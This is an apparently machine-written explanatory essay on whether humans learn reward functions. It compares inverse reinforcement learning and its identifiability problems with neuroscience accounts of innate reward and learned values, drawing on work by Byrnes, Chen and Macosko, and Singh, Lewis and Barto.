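# Do humans learn reward functions? Innate reward, learned values and the comparison with inverse reinforcement learning

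## Reward, value and inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science, closely related to work in psychology and neuroscience, that studies how an agent (a program, an animal or a person) can learn from experience to collect as much reward as possible. A reward function is the rule that assigns each situation a number for how good or bad it is in itself. In the usual set-up, a programmer supplies this rule, and the agent learns how to score well by it but does not learn the rule itself. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent act and tries to work out which reward function would explain its actions.

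Some researchers describe child development as inverse reinforcement learning. On this account, a child watches the adults around her, works out what they care about, and comes to share their values. This fits poorly with reinforcement learning theory, in which a learner has a reward function before it starts learning. In humans, evolution may have supplied that function. Whether humans learn reward functions therefore depends partly on how much of human motivation is innate, which is an empirical question, and partly on what "learn" means. Much of the confusion comes from using "reward" for two different quantities.

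### Reward and value

The standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken a given action in a given state;
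- a reward function, R;
- a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a state, under a given policy, is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards:

V(s) = R(s) + γ × (average value of the next state)

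The average weights each possible next state by its probability. R(s) depends only on the present state, while V(s) also depends on where that state leads, what the agent will do there, and how heavily the agent discounts future rewards.

Suppose an animal holding a token receives food one step later, and then the episode ends. Food has reward 10, the token has reward 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The value of the food is 10, and the value of the token is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the token led to food only half the time, its value would drop to 4.5. If it stopped leading to food, its value would drop to 0. The reward function is the same in all three cases.

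The animal has to learn the token's value of 9. In one common method, each visit to a state moves its stored value part of the way towards the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state. If each visit moves it half of the way, and food is already valued at 10, the token's value goes from 0 to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and approaches 9. In the model, the animal has learned a fact about the world, that tokens lead to food, although to someone watching it seems to have come to like tokens.

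Arora and Doshi also give versions that attach reward to a state and action together, or to the step from one state to the next, rather than to a state alone. The choice is mostly a matter of notation, but attaching reward to states makes the example clearer. If the reward of 10 belonged to the step from token to food, handing over the token would itself carry the reward, and it would be harder to distinguish reward from value.

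### Working backwards from behaviour

*Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the inverse problem, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the mathematical form that later work starts from. In this formulation, an observer has the agent's behaviour, either as a complete policy or as a finite set of recorded trajectories. The observer also has a model of the environment, consisting of the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and assumes that the behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy would bring the agent more discounted reward.

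AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that an observer who wants to infer a reward function from a policy has to assume something about how the two are related. The output is a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. The problem is harder if the observer does not know how rational the agent is, and some theorists take that as a reason to doubt that humans have a single reward function.

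The simplest case has finitely many states and a fully known policy. The actions can be relabeled so that the agent takes a1 in every state. Let P_a be the matrix of next-state probabilities under action a, with one row for each current state, and let R and V be lists of rewards and values, with one number per state. The agent's values then satisfy V = R + γP_a1 V, so V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix.

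The policy is optimal if no other action leads, from any state, to next states with a higher average value. The reward of the present state drops out of this comparison, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a short derivation, because the agent receives R(s) whatever it does in s. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every action a. Putting in the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

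(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every action a

If R is zero in every state, the left side of the inequality is zero, so the inequality holds for any policy. No policy can do better than another when every reward is zero, so the all-zero reward is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes. Any constant reward is also a solution, and so is any solution multiplied by a positive number. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms.

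### Token or food?

A small extension of the token example shows an ambiguity that is harder to dismiss as a technicality than the all-zero reward.

Give the animal a choice. It can take the token (a1), which leads to food and then to an empty state where nothing more happens, or it can walk away (a2), straight to the empty state. Hold the reward of the empty state at 0. The observer sees the animal take the token. With r_token and r_food for the two unknown rewards, Ng and Russell's condition shrinks to one line:

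r_token + 0.9 × r_food ≥ 0

A reward of 0 for the token and 10 for food satisfies the condition with a total of 9, and so does a reward of 9 for the token and 0 for food. Even −5 for the token and 10 for food satisfies it, with a total of 4, which would describe an animal that dislikes tokens but puts up with them to get food. An animal that takes tokens to get food behaves identically in this world to one that wants tokens for their own sake and does not care about food. More footage of the same behaviour would not distinguish them.

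Ng and Russell proposed two rules of thumb for choosing among reward functions that explain the same behavior. One is to prefer rewards that make the observed action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, with a cap on how large any reward can be. The other is to penalize the total size of the rewards, so that most states end up with none.

These defaults are reasonable, but they don't reliably identify the true reward function. In the token world, a unit of reward on the token widens the margin by 1, while a unit on the food widens it by only 0.9 because food comes a step later. With a penalty below 0.9 per unit, the method assigns the maximum reward to both. Between 0.9 and 1, it assigns reward only to the token. Above 1, it assigns zero reward everywhere. No penalty setting recovers the reward function of the animal in the original example.

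Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) later measured, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, how much ambiguity remains when an agent takes better actions more often, though not every time. The frequencies of such an agent's actions indicate how much better one action is than another. In the token world, an observer could infer from these frequencies that the token is worth 9 more than walking away, but not how that 9 divides between token and food. Cao and colleagues proved that even an observer with perfect knowledge of such a policy can choose any value function and find exactly one reward function consistent with both.

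Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. If there are n states and k actions, and rewards may depend on both, the observer has n × k numbers to find. The policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, which Cao and colleagues identify with the values. They describe the basic difficulty of IRL as separating immediate reward from future reward, and the token problem is one case of this. They add that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic agent. In the token world, such a method would attribute the reward to taking the token rather than to the meal.

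Watching more agents does not by itself remove the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal, and a constant reward still remains a candidate.

Observing an agent in different circumstances does help identify its reward function. Cao and colleagues proved that the function can be determined up to a constant from the agent's policies under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. In the token example, setting γ to 0.5 makes the token worth 5 to an animal that wants the food, while it is still worth 9 to an animal that wants the token. If tokens don't lead to food, the token is worth 0 to the first animal and 9 to the second, once both have learned the new arrangement.

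### What IRL was for

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two purposes. One is apprenticeship, in which a machine learns a skill from an expert's behaviour, and the other is to discover the reward function that "a natural system" optimises.

The best-known case of apprenticeship learning is helicopter flight. Arora and Doshi describe how researchers recorded an expert operator, used IRL to learn the operator's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Directly copying the operator's movements would have been more brittle, because a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the reward function still applies. Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct,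 robust, and transferable definition of the task".

An apprentice often doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that finding the unique true reward is unnecessary if every plausible candidate leads to the same result in the application at hand. A robot that wrongly learned "token 9, food 0" would collect tokens as well as one that had learned the true reward, at least until someone changed what tokens lead to.

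A scientist who wants to know what an animal is after, however, has to find out whether it is the token or the food. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that the same question arises all the time with people. Its example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An IRL program might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. In fact she cares about not having flu, and she values the vaccination because it lowers her risk. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of everything it affects. If the vaccination has an intrinsic value of 0, flu counts as −100 for Miriam, and the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, then the vaccination is worth +6 to her. De Font-Reaulx concludes that IRL recovers Miriam's preferences from her choice, but not the reward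 function that helped to generate them.

This criticism seems right about how people often use IRL, but it seems to understate a little what the formalism can represent. An observer can include flu in her model as a later state, which represents the link that de Font-Reaulx finds missing. But she cannot show from Miriam's choice alone that the vaccination carries no reward of its own.

Neither purpose involves a theory of how the agent acquired its reward function. The helicopter engineers assumed the operator's preferences were already formed and tried to infer them. A biologist who used IRL on an animal would infer the same reward function whether it had evolved or the animal had learned it in its first month of life. This is because IRL takes a policy and a model of the environment as inputs, and neither includes the reward function's history.

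### Six things that "humans learn a reward function" can mean

The sentence has at least six readings, and they differ in who does the learning and in what the learning changes.

| Reading | Who learns | What the learning changes |
|---|---|---|
| A species evolves a reward function | A lineage, over generations | The reward function that each newborn starts with |
| A person learns values from a fixed reward function | The person | The person's value function |
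| A person adds new rewards | The person | The person's reward function |
| A person infers someone else's reward function | The person, watching another | A belief about the other |
| A person forms beliefs about their own values | The person, reflecting | A belief about themselves |
| An outside observer infers a person's reward function | A scientist or a program | The observer's model of the person |

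Suppose a four-year-old starts to share her toys. Evolution may have made other people's smiles rewarding to her. If she has learned that sharing brings smiles, sharing has gained value, but its reward is still 0, like the token's. Or she may have come to want to share even when nobody smiles, in which case her reward function now includes sharing. *Value Internalization* (2024), which deals with learning from social reward, addresses this second case. She may also have noticed that her brother loves to share, or decided that she is a generous person. A psychologist watching her may conclude that sharing is rewarding for her.

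The brother, the self-image and the notebook all involve beliefs, which can be false. The girl may be wrong about her brother or herself. A reward function drives her learning but does not describe anything, so it cannot be wrong in this way.

IRL fits most literally when one person infers another's reward function. Psychologists do this, and so do ordinary people. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes theory of mind, the everyday ability to work out what others want and intend, as a form of IRL.

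Learning about one's own values is easy to mistake for acquiring new rewards, since "learning what I like" can mean either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining different functions for the true reward, the learner's current estimate of it, and an outside predictor's estimate of it. In one example, a person is still finding out which films she likes while a recommendation system tries to find out the same thing. The model treats her learning as improving her estimate of a fixed reward function.

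The system has less information than the viewer, because she receives the rewards and it observes only her choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a broad class of learners whose average shortfall from the best choice vanishes over time. They proved that a predictor can learn to identify such a learner's best option, but that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much the learner likes the other options. The model holds the reward function fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that watching thrillers gives the viewer a taste for them, which would be a new reward and would change the function.

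### The claim that children learn values by IRL

A December 2025 news release (University of Washington, 2025) made a strong version of the claim. It contrasted IRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system is given a goal and earns rewards for progress towards it, and stated, "This IRL approach more closely aligns with how humans develop." The psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, who co-authored the study behind the release, added that the values children learn are "more 'caught' than 'taught.'"

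The study itself, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), proposes more cautiously that an AI system could pick up a community's values from observation, much as a child does. The researchers recruited 190 American adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a cooking game. Each player earned points for delivering onion soup and could pass onions to a second cook who had further to walk, though doing so took time. The players did not know that the second cook was a program. In the first round, the Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for the White participants.

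The researchers then used IRL to fit a reward function to each group's play. The function fitted to the Latino group put more weight on the other cook having an onion. An agent using it favoured sharing more strongly than an agent using the other group's function, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts. It also gave away more money in a separate donation task, for which the researchers had translated "onion" into "resource" by hand.

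IRL accounts for only one stage of this. People chose the features that the reward function could use. IRL then fitted the weights, as an outside observer would infer what drives a group of people. The researchers then gave the agent the fitted function as its own reward function, and in the donation task a standard learning algorithm derived a policy from it. IRL does not require giving the inferred function to an agent. For example, Arora and Doshi list getting past a perimeter patrol by learning the patrollers' preferences and route as one use of IRL, and there the intruder infers the patrollers' reward function without adopting it.

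Applied to children, the claim conflates inferring someone else's reward function with adding new rewards to one's own. A child who only did IRL on her parents would learn that they care about sharing, and she might use that knowledge to get what she wants from them. IRL alone would not make her care about sharing herself, and experiments are needed to test whether people adopt the goals they infer in others.

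The claim also tends to be conflated with the weaker possibility that a child learns new values from a fixed reward function. Oliveira and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people learn social norms with the same brain systems they use for ordinary reward learning, and suggest that a child may come to connect a "positive" value with altruism by seeing it or doing it. A child who had wanted approval from the start, and found that sharing brings it, would fit that description without any inverse reinforcement learning.

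Their experiment includes one result about people learning from others. Half of the participants met a helpful partner in the second round and shared significantly more in the third round than in the first. Those who met a selfish partner did not change how much they shared. The helped players may have worked out that their partner valued sharing, come to enjoy sharing, or felt that they owed a favour. The researchers measured only behaviour and acknowledge that they did not examine what the players believed or intended.

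The same goes for the girl with the toys, as long as nothing around her changes. If she shares for the smiles, she should stop once she learns that no more are coming, but if sharing has become a reward in itself, she should continue. If she has learned only that her parents care about sharing, she may never have had a reason to start.

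## The view that reward is innate and only values are learned

On the simplest account of the girl with the toys, sharing has gained value because it brings smiles, but it never becomes a reward in itself. The same is true of everything else she comes to care about. Evolution supplied the reward function, and a person learns only values, habits and a model of the world. This view is the closest to standard reinforcement learning theory.

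### What "innate" adds

In reinforcement learning theory, the reward function defines optimal behaviour as whatever brings the most reward, and it also describes the feedback that the agent receives. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin bases his definition of a human reward function only on the feedback role. He defines it as a person's innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning other values. This definition leaves open whether people maximise reward.

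A program usually receives its reward as a number from outside. People instead see, taste and feel things, and their brains have to generate a reward signal from those perceptions, a point Butlin takes from the computer scientist Andrew Barto. A human reward function is therefore something the brain computes, and one can ask where in the brain this happens and which inputs it uses.

The definition includes the word "innate" because learned values also drive learning. Once the animal has learned a value of 9 for the token, a bell that rings one step before the token appears also gains value, rising towards 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, even though the token's reward is 0. If "reward" meant anything that trains the value of what comes before it, both the token and the bell would be rewards.

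Butlin's examples of positive human rewards are food, sex and some social interactions, and his examples of negative ones are injury and illness. Ice cream, books, sports and specific friendships are not rewards, because people have to learn to value them. A child who has never tasted ice cream has no reason to want it, but one spoonful can change that, presumably because sweetness was already rewarding to her. Similarly, a newborn may enjoy company, but she cannot have an innate liking for the particular neighbor she will befriend at six. She would have made a different friend if she had grown up on another street, even though her reward function would have been the same.

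Defining a human reward function as innate settles part of the debate, because it follows that nobody learns one. The substantive claim is that people have innate dispositions of this kind and that all their other values develop from them. Butlin does not assume that this claim is true, and he gives reasons to doubt that humans have reward functions at all.

Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, uses "innate" to mean simply "unlearned", and points out that experience can alter an unlearned trait. Bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, yet people can come to enjoy them. For someone who loves black coffee, the bitterness may still be unpleasant but outweighed by the lift that follows. Or the innate response may itself have changed, so that bitterness is now pleasant. The second explanation means that learning has changed the reward function, so a strict defender of the innate view has to hold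 that the bitterness is still unpleasant.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

The most detailed version of the innate view comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, he divides the brain by whether a region learns from scratch. The learning subsystem is more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its adjustable connections start at random values, so it produces little of use, perhaps just twitches, until experience tunes it. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, and one of its main tasks is to send reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

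Byrnes compares the steering subsystem to business logic, the part of a program that spells out particular rules, such as which documents to attach to a tax filing from Texas. Some of the brain's rules produce behaviour directly, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and others set rewards. In his account, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Because the state of the body is an input to this rule, the reward of a meal can change from hour to hour while the rule stays the same.

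The division would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run roughly the same algorithm, but the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn.

It would also explain why mammals have two visual systems. Mice flee from a dark shape that expands overhead, which is often a bird. The genome cannot wire the fleeing circuit to the neurons in the visual cortex that represent such shapes, because the cortex learns its patterns from scratch and which neurons will represent them isn't fixed in advance. The innate reaction therefore needs an innate detector, which Byrnes places in a second visual system, in the superior colliculus of the midbrain. Taste and smell also reach the two subsystems by separate routes.

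A fondness for a particular cake shows how an innate reward can lead to a personal goal. When someone first tastes the cake, signals from the tongue go to the cortex and also to the brainstem, where innate circuits trigger salivation, other bodily reactions and reward. The reward is larger than the learning subsystem predicted, so the subsystem updates its predictions. The thought of eating that cake then has value, as do thoughts that tend to lead to eating it, such as a plan to order one. A month later the person phones the bakery, using knowledge of bakeries that is learned, not encoded in the genome. Byrnes thinks a goal like getting out of debt also comes from innate drives and learned concepts together.

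Byrnes argues that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems. He therefore dismisses as rubbish the popular idea of a "lizard brain" beneath a newer, rational one, which his account may seem to resemble. He also thinks the steering subsystem contains the innate drives behind love, guilt and the sense of fairness, as well as base urges.

### The evidence from cell types

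If the genome has to specify hundreds of special-purpose circuits in one part of the brain and little more than a general learning procedure in the rest, the special-purpose part should contain more types of cell. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) argues that the special-purpose part does contain more, based on recent atlases of the whole mouse brain that sort cells into thousands of types by which genes are active in them.

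The atlases showed the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Many neuroscientists had expected to find it in the cortex, where one estimate put the number of types at up to 1,000. The cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum repeat largely the same types from one area to the next. In the brainstem and hypothalamus, most of the small clusters of neurons have their own distinctive types.

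Chen and Macosko express the difference as two scaling laws, in which the number of cell types in a region grows as the number of neurons raised to a power k. This power is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. In an invented example, a region with ten times as many neurons has about 1.6 times as many cell types if k is 0.2, and about 16 times as many if k is 1.2. The cortex can therefore grow mostly by copying existing cell types, with little extra design information in the genome. They suggest this helps explain how the cortex of human ancestors could double in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years. A larger steering subsystem would mostly mean more separate circuits.

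Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as the organism's reward function and cite experiments linking particular drives to particular cells. In rodents, stimulating specific groups of cells can produce thirst, hunger for air, itch, nausea and the experience of social isolation. Patients who received electrical stimulation in the midbrain or hypothalamus have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity. Chen and Macosko accept that the balance of drives shifts during life, such as at puberty, but they treat these shifts as evolved responses, more like a program updating a variable than like learning.

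The cell counts are good evidence that the genome specifies a great deal of circuitry in these regions, but much weaker evidence about reward. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated innate circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of head muscles and adjusts to breathing so that food stays out of the airway. A circuit like that needs specialised cells whether or not it produces reward. They mention hundreds of such routines, which might account for much of the variety of cell types, so one can't infer the number of innate rewards from their number.

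The stimulation experiments are more relevant, because they concern drives. But to show that a group of cells supplies reward in Butlin's sense, an experimenter would also have to show that its activity changes the value of whatever preceded it. Even a long list of innate rewards would not show that all rewards are innate, because a brain could start with hundreds and add more during life.

The paper's support for Byrnes is also not fully independent. Several groups produced the atlases, but Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept they use to interpret the data.

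### The admired scientist

Thirst is an easy case for the innate view, since the body supplies the signal. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind researcher who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, describes a harder one in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He imagines feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. If the shame involves an innate negative reward, something has to trigger it. But the hypothalamus has no representation of scientists or of admiration. Those concepts formed in his cortex as he grew up, in neurons that no gene could have identified in advance.

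Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's name for the question of how symbols connect to what they stand for. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) gives the example of an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics seems to imply that she thinks you are stupid. The genome can't simply wire the relevant neurons to an innate circuit, because learning determines which neurons those are. A learning algorithm could find the connection, but it would need a signal indicating when it is right, which leaves open what computes that signal.

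Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked and admired is innate, rather than learned because admiration brings people other things, as the animal learns to want tokens. He says that children crave admiration from a remarkably young age, including when it gets them nothing else. He believes that the wish exists in every culture but varies a lot in strength between individuals, and that some psychopaths seem to lack it, a pattern more typical of a drive like hunger than of a useful strategy that everyone learns. He also reports that he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat did, even if the bureaucrat could do more for him.

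The Tom Hanks example is weak because a value learned in years when admiration brought benefits could persist, and spread to film stars, without being innate. The early appearance in children is better evidence. According to Carruthers, early emergence, universality and a likely evolutionary advantage together support a claim of innateness. But Byrnes relies here on what he expects parents to agree with, not on measurements. The strongest evidence for innate social rewards comes from animals. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate the animal to seek company.

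### How an innate signal could come to respond to a learned concept

Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) sketches an answer to the grounding problem. Its central component is a set of small learned predictors, which he elsewhere calls thought assessors. Each of them learns to predict one innate signal. Fear of spiders is a simple case:

1. An innate circuit in the brainstem detects something that moves like a spider, and triggers a jittery bodily reaction. The detector is crude. It responds to centipedes and misses an odd-looking spider that keeps still.
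2. The same circuit pulls attention to the spider, so that the cortex represents the spider and its surroundings, and not whatever the person was daydreaming about.
3. A thought assessor takes this activity in the cortex as its input and outputs a prediction of the jittery reaction. The innate signal serves as the correct answer. When the prediction is off, connections change, so that inputs which help to predict the reaction gain influence and the rest lose it.
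4. Later, the mere thought of a spider activates the assessor. Its output goes to the steering subsystem, where innate circuits either accept the prediction and produce the reaction, or override it.

This is how someone can shudder on hearing that there is a spider behind her. The innate circuits can produce the shudder without a concept of spiders because the assessor sends them a signal with a fixed meaning, roughly "jitters coming". Experience determines which thoughts trigger that signal. Byrnes supposes that a brain has hundreds or thousands of assessors, including ones for goosebumps and crying. One of them predicts how good or bad the current thought is overall and works roughly like a value function.

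Laughter is an example of how an innate signal could come to be triggered by things very different from its original causes. In *A Theory of Laughter* (2024), Byrnes starts from the old idea that laughter is a signal of play, like a dog's play bow, which keeps a mock fight from becoming a real one. He proposes that people innately laugh in company when there is some evidence of danger and stronger evidence of safety. For a baby, tickling and peekaboo meet these conditions. In Marblestone's account, a laughter assessor then learns which situations trigger the response, and over the years these include increasingly abstract kinds of threat, confusion and discomfort. Adults laugh at much besides jokes. Byrnes cites the psychologist Robert Provine, whose assistants judged only 10% to 20% of the comments that came just before laughter to be even remotely humorous.

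Marblestone writes that researchers have found the circuits in tickled rats. Byrnes, more cautiously, expects some group of neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem to implement his rule, but he can't say which and thinks nobody has studied it yet. Laughter is a reaction, not a reward, but the example illustrates a general mechanism by which innate signals, including reward, could come to depend on learned concepts.

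Shame needs a further mechanism, because it depends on what somebody else feels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that innate detectors for faces, voices and eye contact signal the presence of another person. For a fraction of a second, that signal draws attention away from one's own bodily sensations, so the cortex associates any feeling it represents at that moment with the other person. Assessors that learned to predict one's own displeasure also respond to this feeling. Because the detector has just fired, an innate circuit treats their output as a sign of the other person's displeasure. If the other person counts as a friend, the circuit produces negative reward, and more of it if the encounter feels important.

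Suppose the admired scientist looks up and frowns. Eye contact sets off the detector while the scientist is thinking about the person who made the mistake. Byrnes argues that this coincidence happens so often that people come to care especially about how others feel about them. The cortex recognizes who is frowning and why it matters. The innate circuit needs only a few simple signals that indicate another person, displeasure, friend or enemy, and high stakes.

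### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes describes the two subsystems, the innate detectors, and the predictors as "rock-solid in my mind". He feels "pretty good" about the roles of attention and of reading other people's feelings. He calls the particular social circuits, including the one that would explain shame, speculative and oversimplified at best, and he can only guess where in the brain many of the parts are. Even the parts he is sure of are his own synthesis, which he does not present as a consensus among neuroscientists.

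He proposes the mechanism of reading feelings partly because, given the rest of his model, he can't think of another way to build most social instincts. This argument is only as convincing as the rest of the model. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he also concedes that the grounding problem might have no solution, in which case he would have to abandon the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He doesn't believe this, but he is right to concede it. If the cortex came with some concepts, innate reward could connect to them directly, and thought assessors would have less to explain.

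Marblestone is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects. He also cites findings that make the general idea more plausible. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the insect's learning centre, as one would expect if a brain trains many predictors on many signals. He also describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which a system has an innate cue for detecting when one object sets another in motion. The system uses this cue to learn to recognise hands, which then help it work out where people are looking. The model supports the claim that simple innate signals can teach abstract concepts, though it does not concern reward.

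### Rewards that depend on memory

Birdsong is the best-understood of Marblestone's examples, and it is hard to classify as either innate reward or learned value. A young songbird listens to an older tutor, memorises the song, and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether a note has moved closer to the tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, and the bird performs the song as learned. On Byrnes's theory, the bird first acquires something like a thought assessor for how well its sound matches the tutor's, then uses it to train its singing.

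It is unclear whether such a bird has learned its reward function. The reward can be written as R(sound, memory), a rule that gives more reward the closer the sound is to the remembered song. Every bird of the species could have this rule from birth. But once a particular bird's memory is fixed, the reward is a function of sound alone, and that function differs between birds that had different tutors. An observer who applied IRL to two such birds without modeling their memories would infer two reward functions. If she included the memories as part of the state, a single function could explain both birds.

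A defender of the innate view can therefore count the memory as part of the state and keep the reward function fixed. That seems fair for the songbird, whose innate rule determines what to remember and how to use it. It also seems fair for the goslings that Byrnes discusses, which follow whatever roughly mother-like object they saw between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, even if it was a boot. But an innate rule explains less when it leaves more to memory. For example, "Find rewarding whatever your community admires" could be innate and still leave nearly all of a person's values to learning.

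The same problem arises in humans because thought assessors are learned predictors. When innate circuits accept an assessor's prediction, that prediction becomes part of the signal that trains the learner. Byrnes agrees that this signal mixes what reinforcement learning theory calls reward and value.

Carruthers argues for innate mechanisms on different grounds, and one that he proposes is similar to the rule about admiration. He thinks that humans evolved a strong tendency for beliefs about how good something is to change how good it feels. People enjoy a wine more when its price leads them to expect a better one, and clean air smells unpleasant to those who expect body odour. In one experiment, telling children that "Squarefaces" are good and "Thinfaces" are bad gave them matching attitudes, while pairing the groups with pleasant or unpleasant things did not. Carruthers suggests that the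 tendency evolved because it let people quickly take on their community's values, which approval and disapproval then reinforced. If he is right, an innate mechanism allows a child to begin to like something before it has brought her any reward.

### Is this behaviourism?

A theory in which people learn their values by reinforcement can sound like behaviourism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner and with the idea that adults can turn a child into anything with the right rewards and punishments. Critics object that children are not so easy to mould. Genes predict much of adult personality, while how parents raise their children seems to have little lasting effect on it, at least within the ordinary range, which excludes abuse and neglect.

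Byrnes replies that the objection conflates two claims. He accepts that people learn their goals and habits by reinforcement during their lives, but he finds it preposterous that parents or other authorities decide what is rewarding. He argues that the reward function is in the child's brain and that parents control only some of its inputs.

Praise is also an infrequent and imprecise signal. Parents give it perhaps a few times a day, and they respond to what they see the child do because they can't see her thoughts. The girl whose parents praise her for sharing might therefore learn to share in general, or only when they are in the room. She may not enjoy the praise, either. If she finds defiant thoughts rewarding in themselves, however, the reward comes at the moment of each thought, possibly thousands of times a day. The innate circuit that could make defiance rewarding is unknown, as Byrnes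 admits.

On this view, the findings about heritability are to be expected. People's innate reward functions differ, partly because of their genes, and people keep learning all their lives. A child adapts to her parents while she lives with them, then tries other company and other work, and gradually settles into whatever suits her own reward function. Byrnes also cites changes in public opinion, such as the American shift on gay marriage, as evidence that what people learn in childhood is not permanent. He allows for exceptions, such as regional accents and some childhood phobias.

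This answers the objection but adds little support for the innate view, because genes can shape personality without affecting the reward function. A small, weak child may learn to avoid fights because she loses them, while a stronger child with the same reward function learns to enjoy them. Heritability also measures only differences between people, so a reward that everyone shares to the same degree would not show up in it, however innate it was.

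## Curiosity, play and how evolution could choose a reward function

People enjoy puzzles, games and finding things out, often with nobody to copy and no prize at the end. If evolution supplied the human reward function, it is not obvious why it would reward these activities as well as survival and having children. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used simulated animals in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* to show how natural selection could favour such rewards.

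### Selecting a reward function

Their optimal reward problem puts one search inside another. The inner search is ordinary reinforcement learning by an agent with a given reward function. The outer search compares reward functions by the fitness of the agents that have them. Fitness stands in for reproductive success, and the researchers compute it from the agent's whole life. The optimal reward function is

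r* = the reward function r with the highest average F(h)

where h is the history of one life lived with r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and the average covers many lives in different environments.

In this model, the agent never observes its fitness and can't alter its reward function. No individual learns the function, although one could say the lineage does.

One candidate is the fitness-based reward function, which rewards only events that add to fitness. The outer search includes this candidate, so the optimal function can't do worse. The simulations tested whether other functions do better.

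### Thirst, boxes and worms

In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal adds one to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but the agent can't eat when it is thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and between 0.5 and 1 when it had just eaten.

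The best function therefore penalised thirst by 0.04 in a hungry agent. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, but some made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents ate too little. Thirst matters to fitness only because it prevents eating, but these functions penalise it directly, so the agents avoid thirst as an end in itself.

A second simulation produced something like play. Two closed boxes contain food, and when the agent opens one, it has a single step to eat before the food escapes. In one version, both boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does then can add to its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives running between empty boxes and opening them. When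 food appeared, they already knew what to do, while agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

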